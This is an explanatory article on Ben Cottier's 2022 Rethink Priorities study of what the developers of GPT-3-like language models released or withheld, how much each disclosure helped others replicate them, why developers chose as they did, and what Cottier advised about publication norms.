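# Ben Cottier's 2022 study of publication decisions for large language models and their impacts

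## The study, its nine cases and what their developers published

*Publication decisions for large language models, and their impacts* is a study of what the developers of GPT-3 and similar AI systems released about their work and what they withheld. Ben Cottier wrote it at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, and it appeared in December 2022 as the sixth of nine posts on how language models spread from one organization to another. Cottier also asked how much the releases helped others build similar models, why developers made the choices they did, and how those choices would change.

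A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It can produce an answer, an essay or working code by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the passage. The American company OpenAI made GPT-3 public in May 2020. With a few examples in its input, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do three-digit arithmetic without further training for those tasks. OpenAI did not let others download it, and over the next two years several companies and research groups built similar models.

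### What a developer needs and what it can release

Cottier counts four inputs to a model: compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent. Compute is the arithmetic that training takes, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so C comes to about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which agrees with the 3.14 × 10^23 that OpenAI reported.

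Compute was also the main expense. In the summary of Rethink Priorities' sequence *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% confidence interval (CI) of $5 million to $33 million. Experiments and failed attempts bring the total to $49 million (90% CI: $15 million to $130 million). A 90% CI here is the range that Cottier is 90% confident contains the true value, usually based more on judgment than on statistics. The raw text for GPT-3 was far cheaper, at an estimated $660,000.

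Talent mostly means engineers who can spread one training run over many chips and diagnose failures. Cottier counts 25 people in GPT-3's core team, and thinks a team needs at least two years of collective experience with models of a billion parameters or more. An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a better way to design or train a model. One example is the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in January 2020, which predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow. DeepMind, Google's sister company at the time, revised those laws in March 2022. Cottier calculates from the revised laws that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, could match GPT-3's predicted error with about a third of the compute.

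Once a model exists, its developer can release several things, and can release any of them without the others:

- **Implementation details** are the written description of the model's architecture, its training process and its hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that the developers choose, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers.
- **Training code** is the software that carries out the training. Without it, a reader of the paper has to write and debug an equivalent.
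- **The dataset** is the text itself, cleaned and in a form the code can use.
- **Weights** are what training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model and modify it, given the hardware. GPT-3's would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the best AI chip on the market in 2022 held 80.
- **Access through an API** lets people send text to the model over a controlled interface and get text back. The developer keeps the weights and decides how fast and in what ways people may use the model. Researchers call this structured access.

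### Diffusion, and why Cottier studied it

Cottier calls all these products of research artifacts, and defines diffusion as what happens when an actor acquires an artifact that already exists. Artifacts can diffuse through open publication or through incremental research, in which a developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better model. Cottier also considered multiple discovery, where two groups reach the same result independently, because it affects how much difference a given publication made. The study did not cover leaks or theft. Cottier knew of no case involving a GPT-3-like model, and two security specialists at the AI company Anthropic could not think of a real-world theft of any machine learning model, though one of them pointed out that a fully successful theft would go unnoticed.

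The study counts a model as a replication only if a new developer trains it from scratch with an identical architecture and its performance comes within 2% of the original's on the same benchmarks (standard tests). Cottier admits that the 2% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It matters because Meta's OPT-175B, the only model counted as a successful replication of GPT-3, barely qualified, with accuracy about 2% lower on average over 14 benchmarks. After publication, readers objected that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse. Cottier replied that if he were starting the project again, he probably would not class it as a successful replication. In that case, nobody had publicly replicated GPT-3 by the end of the study, and his figure of two years for the first replication is a minimum.

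The broader term "GPT-3-like model" covers any dense model trained to predict text one token at a time, with at least 10^23 FLOP and enough data to roughly follow the known scaling laws. "Dense" means that the whole network processes every token, which excludes designs that activate only some sections at a time. Cottier calls the compute threshold a flawed proxy for capability because a developer can waste any amount of compute, and OPT-175B meets the threshold regardless of its quality.

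Cottier's interest in publication decisions comes from a concern about transformative AI, meaning future AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cottier argues that no developer is likely to be first to every insight such a system needs, because the field is large and spending does not produce discoveries at a steady rate. A leading developer that can draw on what others publish will therefore build the system sooner. Diffusion also affects who leads, by how much, and how many rivals are close behind. Cottier thinks close rivals make developers less willing to spend time and money on safety.

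Diffusion also has benefits, because it lets outsiders scrutinize the leading companies and do their own safety research. Cottier did not work out whether these benefits outweigh the harms, but his best guess was that, under the publication norms of 2022, diffusion would speed up AI capabilities overall, since more people work on those than on scrutiny or safety. He also assumed, without argument, that AI systems pursuing the wrong goals are a greater danger than people misusing AI. A reader who rejects these premises can still use the record of what developers published, but has less reason to share Cottier's view of which publications were unwise.

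### How Cottier chose and studied the cases

Cottier started from an existing public database of machine learning systems, filtered it for language models above 10^23 FLOP, and removed by hand those that were not dense. Other people told him of further models, and he asked Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the volunteer research group EleutherAI, about attempts to replicate GPT-3 that he might have missed. By September 2022 his survey had 13 models that met the definition. He ranked the candidates by priority and studied nine in detail. Seven of these are GPT-3-like. The other two, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, fall short of the definition, and he kept them because they looked like failed efforts to reach it. Taken together, his survey and his discussion of individual models point to these nine:

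| Model | Developer | Made public | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | The reference case |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University and Recurrent AI | 2021 | More parameters (207 billion) but about a sixth of the compute; clearly weaker |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup | August 2021 | Nearly the same size, with a larger vocabulary of tokens |
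| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion parameters; better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion parameters; clearly weaker |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | Built on the revised scaling laws; better than Gopher for the same compute |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion parameters; much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta AI | May 2022 | A deliberate copy, about 2% less accurate |
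| BLOOM | BigScience, a collaboration begun by the company Hugging Face and French state research bodies | July 2022 | Similar in size and design, not a copy |

The nine cases exclude GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Cottier calls Megatron-Turing NLG the most notable omission and examined it only in part.

The project, Cottier's first major one in AI governance, took roughly 500 hours. Cottier read papers and other public material, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models and about 13 of whom studied AI governance. Most of the research took place between April and August 2022, so the study largely leaves out anything that became known from September on. Cottier recorded the findings in a spreadsheet, describing it there as an incomplete work in progress,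 with most cells empty and sources that are not always the most reliable available. About 14 outside professionals commented on the summaries. Cottier's manager reviewed the whole sequence but was not an expert on the subject and did not check the reasoning thoroughly.

Seven of the nine cases come from a known population of only 13 GPT-3-like models up to mid-2022, so for those models the sample, though small, is closer to a partial census. The cases are good evidence of what developers in this field did but poor evidence of rates, because Cottier picked them by priority rather than at random, two come from the same company, and a failed project that nobody announced could not have been included. They are also limited evidence about other kinds of AI. Cottier suggests studying the image generator DALL-E and the game-playing system AlphaGo Zero next to see whether the findings hold there.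 He has medium to high confidence in his account of what happened and why, but only low to medium confidence in the predictions and advice he draws from it.

### What the developers released

| Artifact | Record across the nine cases |
|---|---|
| Implementation details | Developers almost always published them |
| Training code | Released for four models, withheld for five |
| Training dataset | Released in full for one model, GPT-NeoX-20B |
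| Weights | No GPT-3-like model's weights available outside its developer until OPT-175B in May 2022 |

The study's main descriptive finding is the difference between the top row and the others. Companies that guarded their code and weights still published the architecture, training procedure and hyperparameter values in their papers. Cottier's accounts differ slightly on how often developers did this. According to the summary from Rethink Priorities, they published these details in all of the case studies, while according to the study itself they "almost always" did. The weaker wording is safer because it comes from the post that sets out the cases one by one.

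The developers were more evenly split on releasing training code. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience released theirs, while OpenAI, DeepMind (for Gopher) and AI21 Labs did not. But counting the models with public code can understate how much usable code was available. NVIDIA had published Megatron-LM, its software for training large models, in September 2019, and the teams behind OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo all built on it.

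Unlike the other developers, EleutherAI made its dataset freely available. It had assembled this collection of text, called the Pile, with no funding or sponsorship. Meta then used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B.

The date when weights became openly available depends on the definition. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, three months before Meta released OPT-175B, but it used too little compute to count as GPT-3-like. (Cottier's posts give two figures for its training compute, 5.0 × 10^22 and 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, both below the threshold.) OPT-175B was only partly open, because researchers had to apply for the weights and the form indicated that they needed at least one relevant publication. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could get the weights this way. BLOOM followed a couple of months later, and anyone could download it. Before May 2022, an organization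 that wanted the weights of a GPT-3-like model had to train one. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, identified incremental research as the prevailing route until then and open publication afterward.

People without access to a model's weights could often still use the model. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, and two other developers followed with the same arrangement. AI21 Labs let anyone who signed up try Jurassic-1-Jumbo for free, and the Chinese technology company Inspur offered Yuan 1.0, a model from Cottier's wider survey. Inspur's use of an API suggests that the arrangement did not depend on one country's companies or rules, although two more examples are too few to establish a trend.

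### Publication delays

Developers also chose when to publish. In work published by Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have had the GPT-3 paper ready four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind could have had the Gopher paper ready nine months earlier. He thinks both developers delayed partly because they wanted to hold back wide access to a powerful model.

Cottier's estimate of the publication delay is better supported for Gopher than for GPT-3. DeepMind's paper on Gopher, published in December 2021, dates the model to December 2020. Cottier subtracted about three months from that year to allow for writing the paper, which left nine. For GPT-3, he knew only that OpenAI had waited "months" after training. He guessed seven, with low confidence, and subtracted the same three months. He thought both delays probably slowed diffusion significantly but did not try to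 quantify the effect. An employee of an AI company also told him offhand that Google had probably held back PaLM for a couple of months, which he treated as weaker evidence.

DeepMind had Gopher, a model better than GPT-3, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, but the public did not know about it for another year. In the summer of 2021, a count of published models would therefore have put DeepMind well behind OpenAI. Cottier could correct for the delay because DeepMind eventually announced Gopher and dated it. He could not do this for models that their developers never announced, and he thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had trained some in secret.

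## How much each kind of disclosure helped others build similar models

Cottier quantified how much each disclosure helped other developers. Each estimate compares what happened with a hypothetical, such as how long EleutherAI's project would have taken if OpenAI had published GPT-3's code. Nobody can observe the hypothetical, so Cottier relied on project dates, a few interviews and his own judgment.

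| Disclosure | Who gained, or would have gained | Cottier's estimate (90% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| All hyperparameters of a GPT-3-like model | Anyone replicating the model | 8% of total compute cost saved (1% to 20%) |
| GPT-3's hyperparameters | EleutherAI, for GPT-NeoX-20B | Two weeks saved (zero to six weeks) |
| GPT-3's training code, had OpenAI published it | EleutherAI, for GPT-NeoX-20B | Two months saved (one to six months) |
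| GPT-3's training code, had OpenAI published it | Meta, for OPT-175B | Two weeks saved (one to six weeks) |
| Large datasets and the code to process them, had they been available | EleutherAI, for GPT-NeoX-20B | Four weeks saved (one to ten weeks) |
| The weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM | People improving models' performance on particular tasks | Half a month of progress (zero to two months) |
| The knowledge that GPT-3 worked | DeepMind and Google | Six months saved (one to 18 months) |

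### Published hyperparameters

Developers find good hyperparameters mostly by trial and error. One hyperparameter is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. Training can become unstable if the rate is too high and is slow if it is too low. Developers usually train many small models with different settings, look for a pattern and extrapolate it to the large model. A developer copying a model can skip part of this search if they know the original's settings.

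Cottier first estimated what the whole search costs. His own intuition was 35% of a project's total compute (90% CI: 10% to 80%). A researcher who had trained large language models in industry told him it was maybe 10%, and definitely between 1% and 30%. Cottier gave the researcher's figures three times the weight of his own:

0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 10% ≈ 16%

The same averaging gives a range of about 3% to 40%. He then halved the result to 8%, with a range of 1% to 20%, because a copier without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of similar published models.

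The estimate depends on the opinion of one outside expert, and Cottier had no data for the halving. Averaging the bounds also produced an upper limit of 40% for the search, although that expert had ruled out anything above 30%. Meta's project shows why the halving is hard to check. Meta took its settings for the model's starting weights from NVIDIA's public Megatron-LM software, so it had a source other than OpenAI. But those settings came from an example script for training a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and that script might not have existed if OpenAI had kept the model's design secret.

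Cottier converted the percentage to dollars by applying it to the estimated total compute cost of OPT-175B, $6 million (90% CI: $4 million to $10 million). A simulation over both ranges gave a saving of about $440,000 (90% CI: $68,000 to $1.6 million). He describes this as the saving "in the case of GPT-3", which is easy to misread because the figure is based on Meta's cost of replicating GPT-3. For GPT-3 itself, which he estimates cost $49 million, 8% would be about $3.9 million.

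Meta's cost is a reasonable baseline for someone copying GPT-3 in 2022, but too low for someone copying it in 2020. Meta used NVIDIA's A100 chips, which Cottier thinks can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 chips OpenAI used, at a similar rental price. He puts the cost of Meta's final training run at $1.7 million, a seventh of GPT-3's. Meta's paper, *OPT* (2022), also puts its model's carbon footprint at a seventh of GPT-3's, and attributes the difference to both the newer hardware and Meta's implementation. The same percentage saving would have been worth more money to someone copying GPT-3 early, on the older chips.

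*Tensor Programs V* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) provides a partial check on the percentage. It describes a way to scale a model's initial weights and learning rates with its width, so that the best settings stay nearly the same as the model grows. A developer can then tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred the settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining.

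The 7% and Cottier's 8% measure different things. Cottier's 8% is the search compute that disclosure saves, as a share of all the compute in a project. The 7% is the compute used by the whole search, as a share of the final model's pretraining alone, as Microsoft's post about the work, *µTransfer*, explains. Cottier assumes that a project uses about three times as much compute as its final run (90% CI: two to five times), so 7% of the final run would be a little over 2% of the project, which is below his 3% to 40% range for the search. If the same small model had been used to tune a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of the full GPT-3, trained on the same amount of text, the search would have used only about 0.3% as much compute as the final run.

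Cottier's figure could still hold for the period he studied. *Tensor Programs V* came out in March 2022, about two months after Meta had finished training OPT-175B, so the early copiers had to use more expensive methods to search for good settings. But the paper suggests that OpenAI's published settings were not the best available. The retuned model outperformed OpenAI's original of the same size and was comparable to one twice as large, though differences in the attention mechanism and numerical precision make the comparison imperfect.

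Developers have since published general formulas for these settings. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models, using nearly a million hours on NVIDIA H800 chips, to find how the best learning rate η and batch size B (the number of tokens processed per step) depend on a model's parameters N and training tokens D:

η = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

B = 0.58 × D^0.571

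The first formula gives a learning rate of about 5.8 × 10^−5 for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. OpenAI used 6 × 10^−5. The second formula gives a batch size of about 2.1 million tokens, while OpenAI used 3.2 million. The close match on learning rate may be partly luck, since Li and colleagues fitted the formulas to models with at most a billion parameters. They also found that performance changes little near the best settings, so someone replicating GPT-3 does not need the exact values.

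Finding such formulas now takes less compute too. The method in *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) needs less than a tenth of the compute of a conventional grid search, which tries every combination of settings. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) reports savings of 10 to 100 times. For continued pretraining, which trains an existing model further on new text, the search in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) took 8.15 × 10^20 FLOP, about 0.3% of GPT-3's training compute. The compute needed for the search barely grows with the size of the target model. Cottier's 8% is plausible for someone copying a model in 2020 or 2021 but probably too high for someone starting now, who can get most of the benefit from a published formula without knowing any particular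 model's settings.

The study's practical example is EleutherAI, which took its hyperparameters from GPT-3 because it could not afford a search at 20 billion parameters. Cottier's best guess in the study is that this saved two weeks, but in the summary from Rethink Priorities he puts the saving at one month (90% CI: zero to three months). The ranges overlap, and he does not explain the difference. I would not read much into differences of less than a factor of two between his estimates.

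### Training code, data and weights

EleutherAI started the code for GPT-NeoX-20B in December 2020 and worked on it for more than a year before releasing the model in February 2022. Because the group aimed to replicate GPT-3, Cottier reasons that OpenAI's code would have saved it a good part of this work. EleutherAI would still have had to adapt the code to its own hardware. Most of the contributors also worked far less than full-time, so any estimate in calendar months is longer than it would be for a company.

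Meta's project was much shorter. A core team of 11 produced the trained model in an estimated 78 days, including 33 days of training. Cottier thinks published code would have saved Meta two weeks, rather than the volunteers' two months, because Meta had more engineers and they were more experienced. The savings are similar as a share of each project, at 18% of Meta's 11 weeks and 14% of the volunteers' 14 months, so the estimates do not show that the volunteers depended much more on outside code.

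The four-week estimate for data is based on EleutherAI's work on the Pile. Removing duplicate text took several days, and Cottier guessed that the whole process took at least ten times as long. He thinks the finished dataset may have saved Meta more than a week, but he is unsure because Meta also used other datasets and outside data can cause problems.

Open weights help with a different kind of work, because they let people fine-tune a model (train it a little further for a particular task) without the limits of an API. Cottier expected the release of OPT-175B and BLOOM to at least double the amount of relevant research. But he put the gain at only half a month, because many researchers could already experiment through GPT-3's API, and another model, GLM-130B, became available within months.

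Cottier expected the release of these weights to have almost no effect on the training of more advanced models. Google and DeepMind had already built models better than GPT-3 by then. He argued that even an early release would not have given anyone the chips and engineers needed to train a larger model. He was also 90% confident that late releases of code sped up the leading developers' future models by no more than a month, since those developers had private code that did the same job.

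Cottier concludes that code, datasets and weights mattered less than implementation details. But his estimates for GPT-NeoX-20B are higher for code (two months) and data (four weeks) than for hyperparameters (two weeks). Hyperparameters are only one part of the implementation details, and the description of GPT-3's architecture and training process may have helped much more. He did not estimate that part, so his ranking is a judgment that his numbers do not support.

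### Diffusion cascades

Withholding a model's code has less effect if other developers publish something similar. Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the way a closed model becomes easier to reproduce as people release the tools, data, smaller models and methods used to make one.

His main example is Megatron-LM, the public NVIDIA software that four of the teams used. NVIDIA wrote it to train an 8-billion-parameter model based closely on GPT-2. OpenAI did not explain or release the software it had used to train GPT-3 across many chips. In April 2021 the Megatron-LM team described how to split training over thousands of chips and released the code, which supplied much of what OpenAI had not disclosed. Similarly, EleutherAI used its Pile dataset to train its own models, and Meta later used the Pile for OPT-175B and gave researchers that model's weights.

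Cottier rated from 1 to 5 how much each kind of release had sped up diffusion. He gave software tools a 5, the accumulation of published methods a 4, and smaller models and datasets a 3 each. These ratings are also judgments, but the top one has better evidence than most of his estimates because the teams' use of Megatron-LM is documented.

It is less clear how much the software lowered the barrier. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 said that with NVIDIA's code and enough money, a high school student could do it. Cottier's similar claim about GPT-3 and the later version of the code seems too strong. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, found Megatron-LM very fast but said that it and a related Microsoft tool were frustrating and slow to extend. Meta had the code, the money and professional engineers, but its copy of GPT-3 was still weaker than the original.

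The software also did not remove most of the cost. Cottier estimates that compute makes up 87% of the combined compute and salary costs of a GPT-3-like model (90% CI: 64% to 98%). CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, gave EleutherAI free compute for GPT-NeoX-20B in order to test new hardware. French research agencies gave BigScience about €3 million of compute for BLOOM. Cottier judges that this kind of sponsorship sped up diffusion more than open-source tools did, and that publicity about GPT-3 sped it up more than either.

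### The effect of knowing that GPT-3 worked

DeepMind and Google had little need for OpenAI's code or data. According to Rethink Priorities, they already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but they didn't know how useful it would be or how predictably performance would improve with size.

Cottier's estimate of six months starts from how early GPT-3 arrived. He combined three answers:

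- The average trend in training compute would have reached GPT-3's level about 25 months later than OpenAI did. He gave this a weight of 30%.
- Leading models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend. Allowing for that, GPT-3 was only two months early. He gave this 50%.
- A researcher at an AI safety lab thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs in this direction about a year early. He gave this 20%.

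The weighted average was 11 months (90% CI: 5 to 17 months). Cottier then lowered it to 6 months, partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. He widened the range to 1–18 months because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans at the time.

The first two answers use the same data but differ by almost two years, so the result depends heavily on the weights. There is also some direct evidence that GPT-3 sped DeepMind up, though it doesn't show by how much. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that the company had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

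Cottier could not separate the effect of the GPT-3 paper from that of inside knowledge or later publicity. OpenAI had tried to limit publicity by writing a dull paper and publishing it without the usual blog post. For the first six weeks, searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with early access to the API began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software. The API kept the weights from other developers, but it also gave the public a much more convincing demonstration than the paper had.

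If the six-month estimate is roughly right, knowing that GPT-3 worked helped the leading developers more than any other disclosure Cottier studied. This knowledge is also the hardest to withhold, because a company that sells access to a model has to show people what the model can do.

### Whether anyone replicated GPT-3

The study's best-known result is that replicating GPT-3 took 23 months, from May 2020 to Meta's release of OPT-175B in May 2022. This figure depends on counting OPT-175B as a replication, which Cottier came to doubt after readers objected. One reader reported that users had complained the model was worse in practice than even GPT-NeoX-20B, but wondered whether comparing it with GPT-3 was unfair, because OpenAI had improved GPT-3 since 2020. Cottier answered that Meta had used GPT-3's original 2020 results for its main benchmarks, though the users who complained may have had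 the improved version in mind.

In January 2023 Cottier added a note saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. He left the rest of the text unchanged for lack of time.

The 23-month figure covered two milestones, and the correction changes both. The first was a successful replication of GPT-3. With OPT-175B excluded, Cottier knew of none by mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after the GPT-3 paper. The second was the release of weights for a model at least as good as GPT-3. GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese startup Zhipu.AI, probably reached this milestone in August 2022, after 26 months, though people had to apply for the weights. Neither change affects how quickly the leading developers matched GPT-3, since DeepMind had trained a better model within seven months.

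The correction also weakens two of the estimates above. The $6 million base for the hyperparameter saving is the cost of a model that fell short of GPT-3, so a true replication would probably have cost more. And if OPT-175B and BLOOM were worse than Cottier thought, researchers had less to gain from their weights. In February 2023 he reversed a separate estimate. He had estimated that even the largest deployment of a GPT-3-like model would use about 20% as much compute as developing it, but he now concluded that the most commercially successful models use far more compute in deployment than in development.

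These dates are also a poor measure of difficulty because Cottier knew of only two serious attempts to copy GPT-3. He attributes EleutherAI's failure to a shortage of chips. Black thought there was a 40% to 50% chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only the compute, an estimate Cottier considered overconfident. A former EleutherAI participant said that the group stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice. If so, replication took a long time both because few developers wanted an exact copy and because making one was hard.

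## Why developers released or withheld models, and what the study advised

OpenAI had tried withholding a language model before GPT-3. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 117 million. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news articles and abusive posts. Over the next nine months, in what it called a staged release, it released larger versions one at a time so that it could watch for misuse at each step.

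Withholding the full GPT-2 did not keep comparable models from the public for long. Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, estimates that a malicious user could have downloaded one within about four to seven months. Two graduate students at Brown University posted their own copy of the full model in August 2019, using $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, which wanted to show off its chips. One of the students thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, partly because similar models were already available.

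Fear of misuse was only part of OpenAI's motive. A senior employee told Shevlane that the decision was also symbolic, because the company wanted researchers to get used to caution before models became dangerous. Staff had also seen a Google blog post that listed writing long, realistic articles as an exciting application, and they wanted to frame the discussion before Google did.

The symbolic argument persuaded at least one person. Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, thought he had replicated GPT-2 by June 2019 and planned to release his copy. OpenAI's head of policy explained the misuse risks to him in a call, and Leahy still leaned towards release. He changed his mind after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm but that a norm of caution would matter later.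 (His copy turned out to be much weaker than he had thought.)

### Why GPT-3 stayed closed for longer

According to Cottier, OpenAI kept control of GPT-3 for longer than GPT-2 because GPT-3 took about a hundred times as much compute to train and because OpenAI released only the API, with no smaller version of the model. Shevlane puts the difference in compute at about ten times, but the cost estimates are closer to Cottier's figure. Shevlane thinks training GPT-2 would have cost $25,000 to $50,000 at cloud prices, while Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, at least 240 times as much.

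EleutherAI's experience is the best evidence that compute was the barrier. The Google program that had supplied chips to the people who copied GPT-2 could not provide enough for a model of GPT-3's size, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. CoreWeave then offered its hardware, but a global chip shortage delayed the company's orders. The engineering was also harder, because GPT-3 had to run across many chips, while GPT-2 generally fitted on one. The absence of a small official GPT-3 probably mattered less, since EleutherAI trained its own model with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and still could not reach 175 billion.

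The senior OpenAI employee called the advantage "tiny" and expected it to last a year at best. Shevlane calls this kind of protection a compute moat, but does not claim that OpenAI planned it. It may have come about mainly as a business strategy.

Cottier also pointed to cost when a reader asked why much smaller companies had caught up so quickly with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Stable Diffusion, a rival, took about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and used chips up to six times as efficient, so he estimated that it was about 36 times cheaper to train. Another reader's figures, $300,000 for Stable Diffusion and $5 million for GPT-3, imply a factor of about 17. Both estimates are consistent with the view that cost affects how quickly competitors catch up, but Cottier's was a quick calculation in a comment thread, and he had not studied image models.

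### The reasons developers had

A developer might publish because impressive results bring prestige and attract staff, funding and users. Publication was also the norm in AI research, and a developer that published first could influence how others used the idea. The reasons Cottier lists for not publishing are protecting a commercial or research lead, avoiding the attention of regulators, and worry about harm, either from misuse or from helping others build more dangerous systems.

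Cottier's best guess is that recruitment and research norms explain why even secretive companies described their training methods in detail. Researchers can judge a result more easily when they know how it was obtained, and they prefer employers who let them earn credit for reproducible work. Shevlane's account of the job market supports part of this. Advertisements for AI researchers often ask for first-author papers at the main conferences, and companies sometimes consider publications when deciding on promotions. This gives researchers a reason to publish, but it doesn't show that a company would have lost recruits by leaving out a list of hyperparameters.

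Commercial motives are easier to see, because they explain why some developers released one artifact and withheld another. NVIDIA released its Megatron code but withheld the weights of the model it had trained with it. NVIDIA sells the chips that such code runs on, so releasing the code encouraged people to buy more chips, while releasing the model would have saved some people from training their own. But the senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA withheld the weights to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2. Neither explanation comes from NVIDIA, and they could both be true.

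AI21 Labs sold access to its models, so it had a commercial reason to withhold the weights of Jurassic-1-Jumbo. The company described its API as a way to speed up AI development and make the technology available to more people. By offering free entry-level access, the company could also attract customers and learn how people used the model. Cottier thinks commercial interest explains most of the decision to withhold the weights, but perhaps not all.

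Google, DeepMind and OpenAI all gave misuse as one reason for withholding models. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were "the single most important reason" and had kept Google from releasing LaMDA, its dialogue model. Turc admitted that this could sound like public relations but believed the managers were genuinely worried. She added that Google hesitated to put generative models even in its own products. This supports her account, because a company that only wanted to keep a model from competitors would have had no reason to hesitate over using it.

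However, Turc is one person describing one part of a large company, and its teams did not all behave alike. Google released the weights of the 11-billion-parameter T5 model in October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Google also released the Switch Transformer in 2021, but did not release LaMDA or PaLM in 2022. Growing concern about misuse could explain this record, as could the models' growing commercial value.

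Other developers released models because the leading companies would not. Cottier calls this reactive openness. Meta's paper on OPT-175B said that restricted access had kept researchers from studying how large language models work, which slowed progress on problems such as bias and toxic output. When BigScience released BLOOM, it said that only a few industrial labs had full access to such models and that it wanted to change this. EleutherAI also wanted to speed up safety research on the largest models. These groups stated their grievance publicly and then acted on it, so it was almost certainly one of their reasons, though it may not have been the only one, especially for a company as large as Meta.

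Most of this evidence doesn't show whether fear of misuse or commercial interest was the stronger motive, because both are reasons to withhold a model's weights. Companies also have good reason to mention only the more flattering motive. Shevlane tried to interview the researchers behind several models that Google, Microsoft and Facebook had quietly withheld, but none of those interviews took place.

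Choices that went against a developer's own interests are better evidence of its motives. In 2019, AI21 Labs thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, but it withheld a GPT-2-like model out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper partly out of concern about more advanced AI, even though its staff worried that another group would publish first. Commercial motives alone do not easily explain that delay. But OpenAI then sold access to the same model through its API, which had begun as an internal research tool.

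### What Cottier advised

In the Rethink Priorities summary, Cottier ranks what developers can publish by its potential for harm, from algorithmic insights at the top through training data, models and software tools to training code. He ranks code below data, although he estimated that code would have saved EleutherAI more time. This is probably because he worries most about the leading developers, who have their own code. A better training method, by contrast, can help every developer, including the one closest to transformative AI. Data was not a serious bottleneck in his cases, but he ranks it high in anticipation of good data becoming scarcer.

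Cottier wanted to slow the arrival of transformative AI, keep the number of leading developers small and help the more responsible ones stay ahead. He knew that this could leave a few companies with too much power, so he also wanted more outside scrutiny of the leaders and some support for safety research elsewhere. He considered compute the best input to control but left it out of his proposals because other researchers had already covered it. His advice therefore deals with the inputs he thought harder to control:

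- **Algorithmic insights.** Leading developers should talk privately about the risks of publishing important ones. Cottier thought researchers at Google were the most important people to reach, because Google had the most resources and its publication decisions had been less consistent than those of OpenAI and DeepMind.
- **Data.** Developers should not openly release large new datasets. If there is enough demand, an owner could offer structured access, letting others train models on the data without giving them a copy. Cottier knew of no earlier proposal for this.
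- **Security.** Leading developers should spend more on protecting their research. He had not examined the costs and benefits closely enough to say how.

Cottier also wanted developers to check whether they were really in a race to publish. OpenAI's worry about Google's blog post in 2019 shows how a company can come to believe it is in one.

Cottier gave a numerical estimate only for the private talks, and he called it an intuitive guess. If top researchers prepared their arguments well, he thought there was a 20% chance (90% CI: 1% to 50%) that the talks would lead the top developers to publish one fewer insight a year as important as the Chinchilla scaling laws. Even one such insight would matter, given how much compute those laws saved.

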